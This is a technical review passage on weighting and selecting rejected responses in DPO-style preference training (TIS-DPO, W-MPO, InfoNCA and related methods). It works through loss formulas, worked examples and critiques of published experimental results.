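2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few active features, tries to reconstruct it. A candidate scores highly if the reconstruction is poor or the features are strongly active.
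3. The program picks images one at a time, adding a bonus for candidates whose features differ from those already selected.

MISP-DPO's selection step doesn't satisfy the conditions for importance sampling. It always picks the three highest-scoring candidates, so any other image has no chance of selection, and no weight can compensate for its absence. The printed gradient formula also omits the sum that would turn the candidates' weights into shares of the total. MISP-DPO is better understood as a way of choosing training data than as importance sampling.

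As such, it seems to help. The table shows the percentage of answers containing hallucinations, meaning details that the image doesn't support, on MMHal-Bench.

| Model | DPO on text only | Random rejected images | MISP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.50 | 36.46 | 32.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.46 | 16.67 | 11.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18.75 | 16.67 | 13.54 |

The benchmark has only 96 questions, so MISP-DPO's lead over random images is three to five answers per model. On HallusionBench, its overall accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points higher.

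Choosing the three images most similar to the matching one worked less well, with hallucination rates of 12.50% for the larger Qwen model and 19.79% for the smaller one. A very similar photograph may fit the description just as well as the original, making it a false negative. The model may also learn the same distinction three times from three similar photographs. These results suggest that variety matters as well as difficulty, whereas the HPS weights are based on each response's score separately.

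### Weighting tokens within a response

A rejected response may be wrong in only one place. If the near miss A contains one wrong date, DPO trains against all of A, including the correct parts. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, address this by weighting individual tokens. (They are a different group from the developers of LiPO.) DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and TIS-DPO gives each term its own weight:

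$$s_w(y) = \beta\,\big(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_n d_n\big)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and each d is a token's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. A weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling β for that token. The loss also contains a correction for drift from the reference model, but removing it made little difference in the experiments.

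The weights come from two additional models, one that favours good responses and one that favours bad ones. For each token, the program computes ρ, the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. The token's weight is e^ρ in a chosen response and e^(−ρ) in a rejected one.

Suppose the bad model gives A's wrong date twice the probability that the good model does. The logarithm of the good model's probability divided by the bad model's is −0.69, which the limit raises to −0.5, so the date has a weight of 1.65. A token that is twice as likely under the good model as under the bad one has a weight of 0.5. Training therefore puts 3.3 times as much weight on the wrong date as on that token.

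Liu and colleagues derive the weights from a hypothetical ideal dataset in which the expected reward is the same at every token position. They treat the real data as samples from the wrong distribution and correct for the difference. The correction is valid in their first objective, where the weight depends on which token appears. But when they solve for the best policy, they treat the weight as depending only on the token's position. The final loss is therefore not an exact correction, so the theory motivates the weights but does not fully justify them, as with WPO's missing ratio.

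Unlike Zou and colleagues, they measured harmful output directly. They gave the trained models prompts designed to elicit dangerous answers, and the classifier Llama Guard judged whether each answer was safe. The table shows the percentage of Llama 2 7B's answers that Llama Guard judged safe.

| Source of token weights | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | Trained on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 74.4 | 56.7 |
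| One model with opposite prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 |
| Supervised training on chosen or rejected responses | 89.6 | 81.4 |
| DPO with normal or swapped labels | 96.7 | 92.6 |

The best version requires two additional DPO runs before the main one. It didn't make the model noticeably less helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF, where its helpfulness score was 8.0, compared with 7.9 for ordinary DPO. Opposite prompts, such as telling the model to be harmless or harmful, worked better when the model had generated the training data itself, raising the share of safe answers from 49.8% to 68.3%.

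Setting all the weights to 1 gave 74.9% safe answers, about the same as DPO. Random weights gave only 21%, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that accurate weights matter. But they describe these weights as random numbers between −0.5 and 1.5. If they were spread evenly over that range, a quarter would be negative and would push tokens in the wrong direction, whereas the real weights are always positive.

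The limits on ρ also allow weights of up to 4.48 in chosen responses but only 1.65 in rejected ones, so some of the improvement could come from giving chosen responses more weight overall. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would test this, because it would keep the average weight the same but remove the information about which tokens matter.

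## Weighting groups of responses by distance from average quality

HPS has a single chosen response, so it suppresses the near miss A even though A scored 0.8 out of 1. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) would treat A as a good answer. It accepts the responses to each prompt that score above their average quality and rejects the others. Training then favours the accepted set over the rejected set. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *SWEPO* as Simultaneous Weighted Preference Optimization and later renamed it. The weighted form, W-MPO, gives more influence to responses far from the average in either direction.

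### Comparing two sets

Write S⁺ for the accepted set and S⁻ for the rejected set. The unweighted MPO loss is

$$L_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in S^+} e^{s(y_i)}}{\sum_{i \in S^+} e^{s(y_i)} + \sum_{i \in S^-} e^{s(y_i)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to sets, where a set's score is the logarithm of the sum of e^s over its responses. It is also the Plackett-Luce probability that the first pick comes from the accepted set. With one accepted response, the loss becomes the unweighted softmax loss that HPS builds on, and with one response in each set, it becomes the DPO loss.

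The mean score in the four-response example is 0.55, so Y and A form the accepted set and B and C form the rejected set. The sum of e^s is 2.571 for the accepted set and 1.607 for the rejected set, which gives the accepted set a probability of 0.615.

W-MPO multiplies each term by a weight that grows with the distance between the response's score and the prompt's mean score q̄:

$$w_i = e^{\alpha\,|q(y_i) - \bar q|}$$

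Let P be the weighted sum over the accepted set and N the weighted sum over the rejected set. The loss is then −log P + log(P + N). Differentiating it with respect to one implicit reward gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(y_i)} = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{N}{P+N}\cdot\dfrac{w_i e^{s(y_i)}}{P} & \text{if } y_i \text{ is accepted} \\[2ex] \phantom{-}\dfrac{N}{P+N}\cdot\dfrac{w_i e^{s(y_i)}}{N} & \text{if } y_i \text{ is rejected} \end{cases}$$

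The first fraction is the probability that the loss currently assigns to the rejected set, and it plays the same role as DPO's factor. It sets the total upward push on the accepted set and the equal downward push on the rejected set. Each response's share of its set's total is proportional to w_i e^(s(y_i)).

With α = 1, the weights and pushes in the example are as follows. Positive numbers raise a response's log-probability.

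| Response | Distance from mean | Weight | Push without weights | Push with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | +0.45 | 1.57 | +0.183 | +0.198 |
| A | +0.25 | 1.28 | +0.202 | +0.179 |
| B | −0.15 | 1.16 | −0.239 | −0.198 |
| C | −0.55 | 1.73 | −0.145 | −0.179 |

W-MPO gives the largest weight to the useless answer C, whereas HPS with a positive γ gives its largest weight to the best rejected response. At the first training step, when all implicit rewards are zero, W-MPO pushes C down about 1.5 times as hard as it pushes B. In the table, it pushes B down slightly harder than C because the policy has already made C much less probable.

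How much this weakens the downward pressure on C depends on β. C's probability has fallen to about 1/150 of its original value, which at β = 0.1 reduces its term to 0.61 of the starting value. At β = 0.01, the setting in most of the later MPO experiments, the same fall would reduce the term only to 0.95. Training would then keep lowering C's probability almost as strongly as before, with the risk of squeezing described earlier.

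The weights can correct the order of responses within the accepted set. The loss never compares Y with A, and without weights it pushes A up more than Y because A already has the higher implicit reward. If the policy were a table with a separate score for every response, A's lead would keep growing. With α = 1, Y gets the larger push and eventually overtakes A.

With only two responses, the weights have no effect. Both scores are equally far from their mean, so the two weights are equal and cancel, leaving ordinary DPO. A pair of near-identical answers then counts as much as an excellent answer paired with a useless one.

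### Two versions of the weight

The first version of the paper gives two formulas that weight rejected responses differently. One defines the weight by absolute distance, as above. The other adds α(q − q̄) to the implicit reward of every response, which is equivalent to a weight of e^(α(q − q̄)). Accepted responses get the same weight under both formulas, but the second gives B a weight of 0.86 and gives C, the worst response, the lowest weight, 0.58.

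Switching between the two formulas is equivalent to reversing the sign of γ in HPS. The second formula weights rejected responses in proportion to e^(αq), as HPS does with γ = α, while the first weights them in proportion to e^(−αq). In the example, the second formula would push B down with a strength of 0.177 and C with only 0.072. The code in the latest version uses absolute distances, which fits the stated aim of emphasising the best and worst responses.

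### Responses near the mean

A very small change in a response's score can reverse the direction of training. If B's score is b, the mean in the example is (1.8 + b)/4, so B joins the accepted set when b exceeds 0.6. At the first training step with α = 1, a score of 0.61 pushes B up by 0.089 and a score of 0.59 pushes it down by 0.182, although a rater can't reliably distinguish scores that close.

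The exponential weight limits this problem only by giving more weight to responses farther from the mean. A response exactly at the mean still has a weight of 1 and falls into the rejected set. The first version also describes weights equal to the distance from the mean, or its square, which would be zero at the mean. However, its printed algorithm calculates these weights but leaves them out of the loss, so it is unclear which form the experiments used.

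The split also depends on which responses are in the list. If two answers with scores of 1.0 and 0.9 replaced B and C, the mean would rise to 0.925, and training would push down both A and the answer that scored 0.9. If B instead appeared with three answers scoring 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the mean would be 0.175, and training would push up both B and the answer that scored 0.2. Like the runner-up in a Plackett-Luce ranking, a bad answer can gain probability because the others are worse. A fixed quality threshold would avoid this, but some prompts would then have no accepted or no rejected responses.

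In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) have the policy write many responses to a prompt, then train it on the highest-scoring one and a small selection of rejected ones. They argue that selecting only by extreme scores misses mediocre answers that the policy often writes. One of their selection methods groups the responses by meaning and takes the worst from each group. Another selects responses so that every low-scoring answer is similar to at least one of those selected, assuming that suppressing one answer also suppresses similar ones.

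This reasoning is hard to reconcile with W-MPO, which gives mediocre answers the smallest weights. The AMPO loss also uses the signed formula, so it gives more weight to the better rejected responses. If the selection were Y, A and C, the mean would be 0.6, and A would count as rejected despite being above the mean. At α = 1, A would have a weight of 1.22, compared with 0.55 for C.

### The argument about bias

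Gupta and colleagues also argue that using more responses per prompt reduces "alignment bias". Their theorem concerns a measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. The bias is the difference between the attribute's average in the trained model's responses and its average over all acceptable responses. With k accepted and k rejected responses per prompt, they conclude that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bias}] \le \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

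where σ_max is an upper limit on the attribute's standard deviation among the acceptable responses to any one prompt. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the bound is 100 tokens with one accepted response and 50 with four.

The proof assumes that the accepted responses are independent samples from the distribution of acceptable responses, that the attribute's variance is bounded, and that the model can represent the true distribution. It then sets the trained model's average equal to the accepted samples' average, and it doesn't use the rejected responses at any step. Equating the averages would be reasonable for a model that imitates the accepted samples, but MPO's loss depends only on differences between implicit rewards and doesn't make the policy match the accepted responses' average length.

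The bound is also very loose for a large dataset, because random errors on different prompts largely cancel. With 64,000 prompts and one accepted response for each, the standard error of the average length would be about 0.4 tokens. Four responses per prompt would reduce it to 0.2. A systematic error would not shrink. If the rater favours long answers, the accepted responses will be too long on average, and adding more will only make the estimate of that excess more precise.

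The argument also doesn't favour a set loss over a pairwise one, because DPO could use the same samples by comparing every accepted response with every rejected one. Gupta and colleagues object that this takes k² comparisons, but the step that takes the most compute is calculating each response's log-probability, which the program needs to do only once per response if it processes them together.

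### InfoNCA and its finite target

InfoNCA uses the same lists of scored responses but does not divide them into sets. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, train the policy's implicit rewards to match a softmax of the quality scores. (They are a different group from the developers of S-DPO.) With a temperature τ, the loss is

$$L_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} t_i \log \frac{e^{s(y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(y_j)}}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e^{q(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{q(y_j)/\tau}}$$

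The loss's gradient with respect to s(y_i) is the response's current share of the total e^s minus its target share t_i. At τ = 1, the targets in the example are 37% for Y, 30% for A, 20% for B and 13% for C. The current shares are 29%, 32%, 24% and 15%, so a training step raises s for Y and lowers it for the other three.

The gradient vanishes when every share matches its target, which means that

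$$s(y_i) - s(y_j) = \frac{q(y_i) - q(y_j)}{\tau}$$

InfoNCA therefore gives each gap a finite target size, set by the difference in quality. W-MPO has no such target. Its loss approaches zero only as the probabilities of all the rejected responses approach zero, whatever their weights. The weights affect how the policy approaches this limit and which responses it favours within each set.

Because its targets are finite, InfoNCA can make a bad response more probable. If C's implicit reward fell to −2, its share would be under 4%, and training would raise it back towards 13%. Gupta and colleagues present this as a weakness. They also call InfoNCA's stationary point suboptimal, because the softmax that matches the target uses implicit rewards rather than the policy's own log-probabilities.

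The second objection is mistaken about the purpose of the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited model capacity, matching the implicit rewards gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. That policy is proportional to π_ref(y)e^(q(y)/(τβ)). If training matched the log-probabilities instead, two answers with equal scores would have to be equally probable, even if the reference model would almost never produce one of them. The reference model would no longer limit how far the policy could move from it.

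A finite target leaves a bad response with some probability. This is harmless for a mediocre answer, but a developer may want dangerous instructions to have zero probability. InfoNCA can come close to that with a small τ. As τ approaches zero, it becomes the softmax loss with a single chosen response, which is DPO when there are only two responses.

All these losses stay the same if every implicit reward falls by the same amount, so MPO and InfoNCA share DPO's tendency to lower the probability of good responses. Chen and colleagues developed a second loss, NCA, to counter this. NCA trains each implicit reward towards its own target instead of training only the differences between rewards.

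In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench. DPO scored 7.34 with one pair per prompt, 7.22 when it paired the best response with each of the other three, and 7.38 with all six pairs. But InfoNCA won 56.9% of direct comparisons with one-pair DPO, while three-pair DPO won 58.1%. These results don't establish that using the sizes of the responses' quality scores helps beyond the benefit of extra responses.

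### The first experiments

For the 2024 version, Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 scored each response from 0 to 10. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 9.29 | 12.61 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 8.41 | 13.36 |
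| InfoNCA, retrained | 10.51 | 11.88 |
| Set loss, one accepted response, no weights | 10.73 | 15.19 |
| Set loss, split at the mean, no weights | 11.14 | 16.06 |
| Set loss, absolute distance as weight | 11.70 | 16.30 |
| Set loss, squared distance as weight | 11.94 | 16.64 |

The rows allow a rough breakdown of the improvement over DPO with three pairs. Comparing the best response with the other three at once added 1.8 points to the length-controlled win rate. Splitting the responses at the mean added another 0.9, and the better of the two weights added 0.6. Gupta and colleagues report the last gain as 3.6%, which is a relative increase. They give no standard errors for these results. On the older AlpacaEval, the squared weights lowered the win rate from 88.81 to 87.90, and the set loss with a single accepted response did best, at 89.12.

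The comparison with InfoNCA is also less clear than it looks in the table. The model that InfoNCA's developers trained had a length-controlled win rate of 16.82, higher than any SWEPO result. They started from a different Mistral model and updated only a small set of added parameters, while Gupta and colleagues updated the whole model.

### Results in the latest version

The latest version adds Llama 3 models and on-policy data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 each generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored them. The results below have standard errors between 1.3 and 1.5 points.

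| Method | Llama 3, length-controlled | Llama 3, raw | Mistral, length-controlled | Mistral, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.1 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| MPO | 49.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| W-MPO | 52.1 | 52.5 | 29.5 | 30.6 |

Most of the gain again comes from the set loss. On Llama 3, MPO led DPO by 7.9 points after length control, and the weights added another 3.1. On Mistral, the set loss added 1.4 points and the weights 1.3. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between MPO and W-MPO is about 2 points, so neither gain from the weights is clear by itself, though both are positive.

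MPO's lead over DPO was larger before length control on both models (12.8 points on Llama 3 and 4.8 on Mistral). This suggests that the MPO models wrote longer answers, which would be unexpected if using more responses reduced length bias.

The published settings also leave the size of the weights in doubt. The code divides the quality scores by α, adds each response's distance from the mean to its log-probability ratio, and multiplies the sum by β. The effective weight is therefore

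$$w_i = e^{\beta\,|q(y_i)-\bar q|/\alpha}$$

Gupta and colleagues recommend α = 10 and β between 0.01 and 0.05. On UltraFeedback's ten-point scale, a response 4 points from the mean would then have a weight between 1.004 and 1.02. Weights this close to 1 make W-MPO practically the same as MPO, so any difference in their scores would be mostly noise.

A test of different α values on a Mistral base model adds to the confusion. The length-controlled win rate fell from 20.3% to 14.43% at α = 0.01, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to overly compressed differences between scores. If they are right, α multiplies the scores, and a very small value should reproduce unweighted MPO, which reached about 20.5% on the same model. If α divides the scores, as in the code, a response 4 points from the mean would have a weight of about 55 at β = 0.01, and the drop would be evidence that strong weights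 do harm.

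## Experiments on how much the rejected response matters

All the weighting methods assume that the choice of rejected response makes a real difference to the trained model. The most direct test keeps DPO's loss and the chosen responses fixed and changes only the rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and concluded that rejected responses matter much less than chosen ones. Other studies found large effects, but they disagree about which rejected responses work best.

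### The DPO optimum as a ratio

Pan and colleagues first derive the policy that minimises DPO's loss with unlimited data. For one prompt, let π_cho be the distribution of chosen responses and π_rej the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose that each pair contains an independent draw from each. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{cho}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rej}}(y)}\right]^{1/\beta}$$

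The earlier formula for ideal rejected responses is the special case in which the chosen responses come from the reference model.

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, because when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimal policy is π_cho, the distribution of chosen responses. They add that the quality of the rejected responses may matter little, since two rejected distributions that differ only where π_cho is small can produce similar ratios. The invented example below tests this second claim at β = 0.1.

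| Response | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected, mostly bad | Rejected, mostly fair | Rejected, almost never bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fair | 50% | 19% | 40% | 60% | 89.9% |
| Bad | 30% | 1% | 50% | 30% | 0.1% |

With either of the first two rejected distributions, the optimal policy produces the good response more than 99.9% of the time. With the third, it produces the bad response 93% of the time. Bad responses are rare among the chosen responses, but they are still ten times as common there as among the rejected ones. Good responses are only eight times as common, and the exponent of 10 magnifies the difference. The quality of the rejected responses therefore stops mattering only if the rejected data contain every kind of poor response often enough to keep its ratio of chosen to rejected frequency low.

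The formula is also symmetric in the two distributions. Doubling a response's share of the chosen data has the same effect as halving its share of the rejected data, so the formula alone can't show that chosen quality dominates.

If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can fit them all, outside weights don't change the optimum. The choice of pairs doesn't change it either, provided the comparisons link all the responses.

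Finite training doesn't meet these conditions. In the UltraFeedback experiments of Pan and colleagues, each of the 41,633 prompts had one pair of responses with one preference label, and the model trained on the data twice. For a single pair, the ratio is infinite for the chosen response, zero for the rejected one and undefined for any other response. What the model learns about other responses depends on its shared parameters and on when training stops.

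They also prove that a training step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. They assume that training can adjust each response's implicit reward separately, which isn't true of real models. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never", for example, the probability of "Yes" rose. Including good responses in the data is still sound advice, because training on a dataset without them doesn't directly raise their probability.

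### When online DPO becomes supervised training

Pan and colleagues also analyse a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes a new rejected response at each step. They show that this method is nearly the same as supervised training on the chosen responses.

The argument concerns the factor in DPO's gradient, σ(z) with z = s(y_r) − s(y_c). When the two implicit rewards are close, this factor is approximately 1/2 + z/4. The constant 1/2 multiplies the average of the log-probability gradient g(y_r) over the policy's own responses, which is always zero. The rejected responses therefore cancel out of this part, leaving only the push towards the chosen ones. The z/4 part adds a KL penalty and slightly weakens the push towards chosen responses that the policy has already learned. For small β, the result is approximately

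$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

This cancellation requires that the rejected responses were not selected for quality. If a reward model picks the worst of several samples, the average of g(y_r) is generally no longer zero, and the rejected responses affect training again. The approximation also becomes inaccurate when the chosen response has a large lead. At a lead of 2, the true factor is 0.119, but the approximation gives zero.

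In the matching experiment, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, and supervised training on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Across both datasets and five benchmarks, online DPO scored slightly higher in nine of ten comparisons.

Ordinary DPO, with the worst available response as the rejected one, did better than supervised training on several other tests. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 64.8 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, against 61.6 for supervised training; 77.4 against 74.1 on IFEval; and 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Both methods used the same chosen responses, so the rejected ones may account for the difference of three to five points, although supervised training also used twice the learning rate.

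### Swapping one side of the pair

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt from several models. They scored the responses with a Skywork reward model and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already undergone supervised training and scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates, averaged over three runs.

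| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 1.7 points on Open Assistant 2 and 2.9 on UltraFeedback, while changing the chosen response moved it by 5.7 and 10.7. It is fairer to compare these effects per unit of reward. On UltraFeedback, moving from low to best chosen responses raised their average reward by 4.0, and the win rate rose by about 2.7 points per unit. Moving from high to worst rejected responses lowered their average reward by 5.3, and the win rate rose by about 0.5 points per unit. Better chosen responses also widen the reward gap between the two responses, but at 0.5 points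 per unit, the wider gap would explain only about 2 of the 10.7 points.

Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend as the rejected response changes in quality. On UltraFeedback, however, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all fell with each improvement in the rejected response. The effect is small, but it conflicts with the idea that rejected responses are most useful for training when they are almost as good as the chosen ones.

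A second experiment separated the quality of the chosen responses from the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. With the chosen responses held fixed, using worse rejected responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6 to 33.0 in one comparison and from 28.4 to 29.2 in another. Two of these datasets had the same rejected responses, and the one whose average chosen reward was only 0.58 higher scored 3.2 points higher.

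The source of the rejected responses may matter more than their quality. Replacing 10% of the pairs with pairs that included one of the model's own responses raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4. Pan and colleagues say that the chosen responses stayed the same. If so, a few on-policy rejected responses helped more than any change in quality grade. This would fit WPO's one-sided test, which also favoured on-policy rejected responses. But Pan and colleagues' printed algorithm makes the model's response the chosen one whenever it scores higher than the original, so the gain may come partly from better chosen responses.

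### Choosing among the model's own samples

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects when the model being trained wrote all the responses. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards. For each prompt, they took the minimum, the maximum and the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven responses form 21 pairs. They used four starting models, two based on Llama 3 and two on Mistral, and trained a separate copy of each on each kind of pair.

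Pairing a chosen response at μ + 2σ with a rejected one at μ − 2σ usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than pairing the maximum with the minimum. With the same chosen response but a rejected one at μ + σ, the win rate was 34.63%. Changing only the rejected response therefore changed the win rate by 13.5 points, nearly five times the largest effect in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

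Very poor rejected responses were also a bad choice. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with longer lists. The first row comes from SimPO's developers, so small differences from the other rows may reflect differences in training.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | Worst of 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
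| Best of 400 | Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Best of 400 | Worst of 5 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |

The last two rows use the same rule for the chosen response, so the 7.1-point gain after length control comes from not using the very worst samples as rejected responses. Raising the chosen response from the best of 5 to the best of 400 added only 0.9 points. The rejected response mattered more than the chosen one here, unlike in the experiments of Pan and colleagues.

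Pairs of the maximum and minimum produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. Squeezing is another possible cause, since the worst of several hundred samples may be a response the model rarely generates. Either way, the result adds to the suspicion that HPS benefited from a weak pairwise baseline.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples is on average about 1.2σ below the mean, and the lowest of 400 about 3σ. Pan and colleagues used the lowest of five as their "worst" response, which is close to what Xiao and colleagues recommend, and never tested the extreme cases that did badly. They also cite a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues that found similar results whether the rejected response was the worst of several samples or a random one.

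### Grades of difficulty in mathematics

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, took the opposite approach and looked for harder rejected responses. They compare a language model to a search engine's retriever, the component that finds candidate documents, and training retrievers relies heavily on hard negatives. They trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, on GSM8K problems with three rounds of DPO. The chosen response was always correct, and the rejected one came from one of four grades:

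1. a response to an unrelated prompt from UltraFeedback
2. a response to a different GSM8K problem
3. a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 1
4. a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 0.7

A lower temperature makes the model favour its more probable tokens. Test accuracy rose at every step, from unrelated text to low-temperature errors.

The step from another problem's answer to a wrong answer to the same problem is easy to explain, because the model can reject an answer to another problem by its subject alone, without checking any arithmetic, and would almost never give that answer anyway. The step between the two temperatures is more informative. Both grades consist of wrong answers, so they have the same quality score, but the model is more likely to make the low-temperature errors. The experiment therefore supports choosing rejected responses by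 their probability under the policy, as WPO's weight does. It doesn't test HPS's premise that closeness in quality helps.

Jin and colleagues also varied the temperature in open-ended chat, with Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Llama 3 70B judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2. Lowering the temperature improved performance down to about 1 for Mistral and 0.9 for Gemma. Below that, performance fell because the responses to a prompt became so similar that the chosen and rejected ones were hard to tell apart. The chosen responses came from the same samples, so the temperature changed them too.

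For their main chat models, Jin and colleagues sampled ten responses and used the worst two or three as the rejected ones, rather than responses close in quality to the best. Sampling more responses improved results, but some of the improvement may come from the chosen response, since the best of ten is also better than the best of four.

### Pairs with small quality gaps

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in rating between the chosen and rejected responses, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the wide-gap pairs gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2 and the narrow-gap pairs the worst. This doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected response, because a wide gap usually requires a highly rated chosen response.

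Their next experiment is more useful because it kept the pairs and changed how training used them. They first trained with DPO on the wider-gap pairs, then either trained on the remaining 7,387 narrow-gap pairs with DPO, discarded them, or used only their chosen responses for supervised training. The supervised version had the highest length-controlled win rate. The narrow-gap pairs thus contained good examples to imitate, even though comparing the two responses was less useful.

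The full method, MixDPO, scored 14.4 on AlpacaEval 2 after length control, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO, but it scored lower on Arena-Hard (16.6 against 20.4). Extending supervised training to about half the dataset lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 3.8, almost exactly the model's starting score. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chosen responses account for nearly all of the improvement. The long final stage of supervised training may have undone what the model learned from DPO.

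The best rejected response can also depend on what the model is supposed to learn. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compares two kinds of rejected response for a model that imitates how a particular user writes book reviews. The comparison uses ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's own review. With DPO, the model scored 0.360 when the rejected responses were other users' real reviews and 0.332 when they were reviews written by a language model. Real reviews may teach the model what distinguishes one user from another, whereas artificial ones may mainly teach it to avoid sounding like a language model. But two other training methods in the comparison scored higher on ROUGE-1 with the artificial reviews.

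### Why the results differ

One likely reason for the disagreement is where the chosen responses came from. Pan and colleagues used responses from several models, some of which may have been better than anything the trained model usually produced. Imitating such responses improves a model whatever they are paired with. Xiao and colleagues took the chosen and rejected responses from the same model, and the two differed only in their reward model scores. More of the information then comes from the contrast between them, and a poorly chosen rejected response makes that contrast less informative.

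The kind of task also matters. When answers can be checked, even nearly correct answers can be labelled reliably, and researchers often look for likely mistakes to use as rejected responses. For example, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a DPO baseline for question-answering that samples 16 answers and rejects the most frequent wrong one. For open-ended tasks, *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) still pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest.

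Noise in the reward model could explain much of this difference. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. If two responses lie one standard deviation apart in measured reward, as μ + 2σ and μ + σ do, the lower-scoring one is actually better about 24% of the time. For μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ, this happens about 0.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results from closely scored pairs to the difficulty of telling the responses apart, but wrong labels would have a similar effect.

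### Separating weighting from data selection

These experiments change the training data, whereas a weighting method changes how much each response counts. The two can amount to the same thing. *Ada-RS* (2026), a method for training models to reason at length only when it helps, keeps a candidate pair with probability

$$p = \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{reward gap} - \text{largest gap}}{\beta_{\text{rs}}}\right)$$

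where β_rs sets how strongly it favours wide gaps. In the four-response example, with β_rs = 0.4, it would keep the pair of Y and C every time, the pair of Y and B 37% of the time and the pair of Y and A 14% of the time. Averaged over many draws, this gives the same gradient as multiplying the three DPO losses by 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Selecting pairs and weighting them from outside the loss then differ only in noise and in the amount of computation.

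To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to use the same lists of responses, chosen responses and number of training steps in four runs:

| Run | Rejected responses used | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | All | All the same |
| Weighted | All | Based on quality |
| Shuffled | All | The same weights, assigned at random within each list |
| Sampled | Drawn in proportion to the quality weights | All the same |

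The WPO experiments lacked the shuffled run as a control. If the sampled run did as well as the weighted one, developers could get the same benefit by choosing their data differently. With weights outside the logarithm, the two runs should differ only by noise. With the full HPS loss, any difference beyond noise would measure the effect of putting the weights inside the logarithm. None of the studies discussed here reports all four runs.
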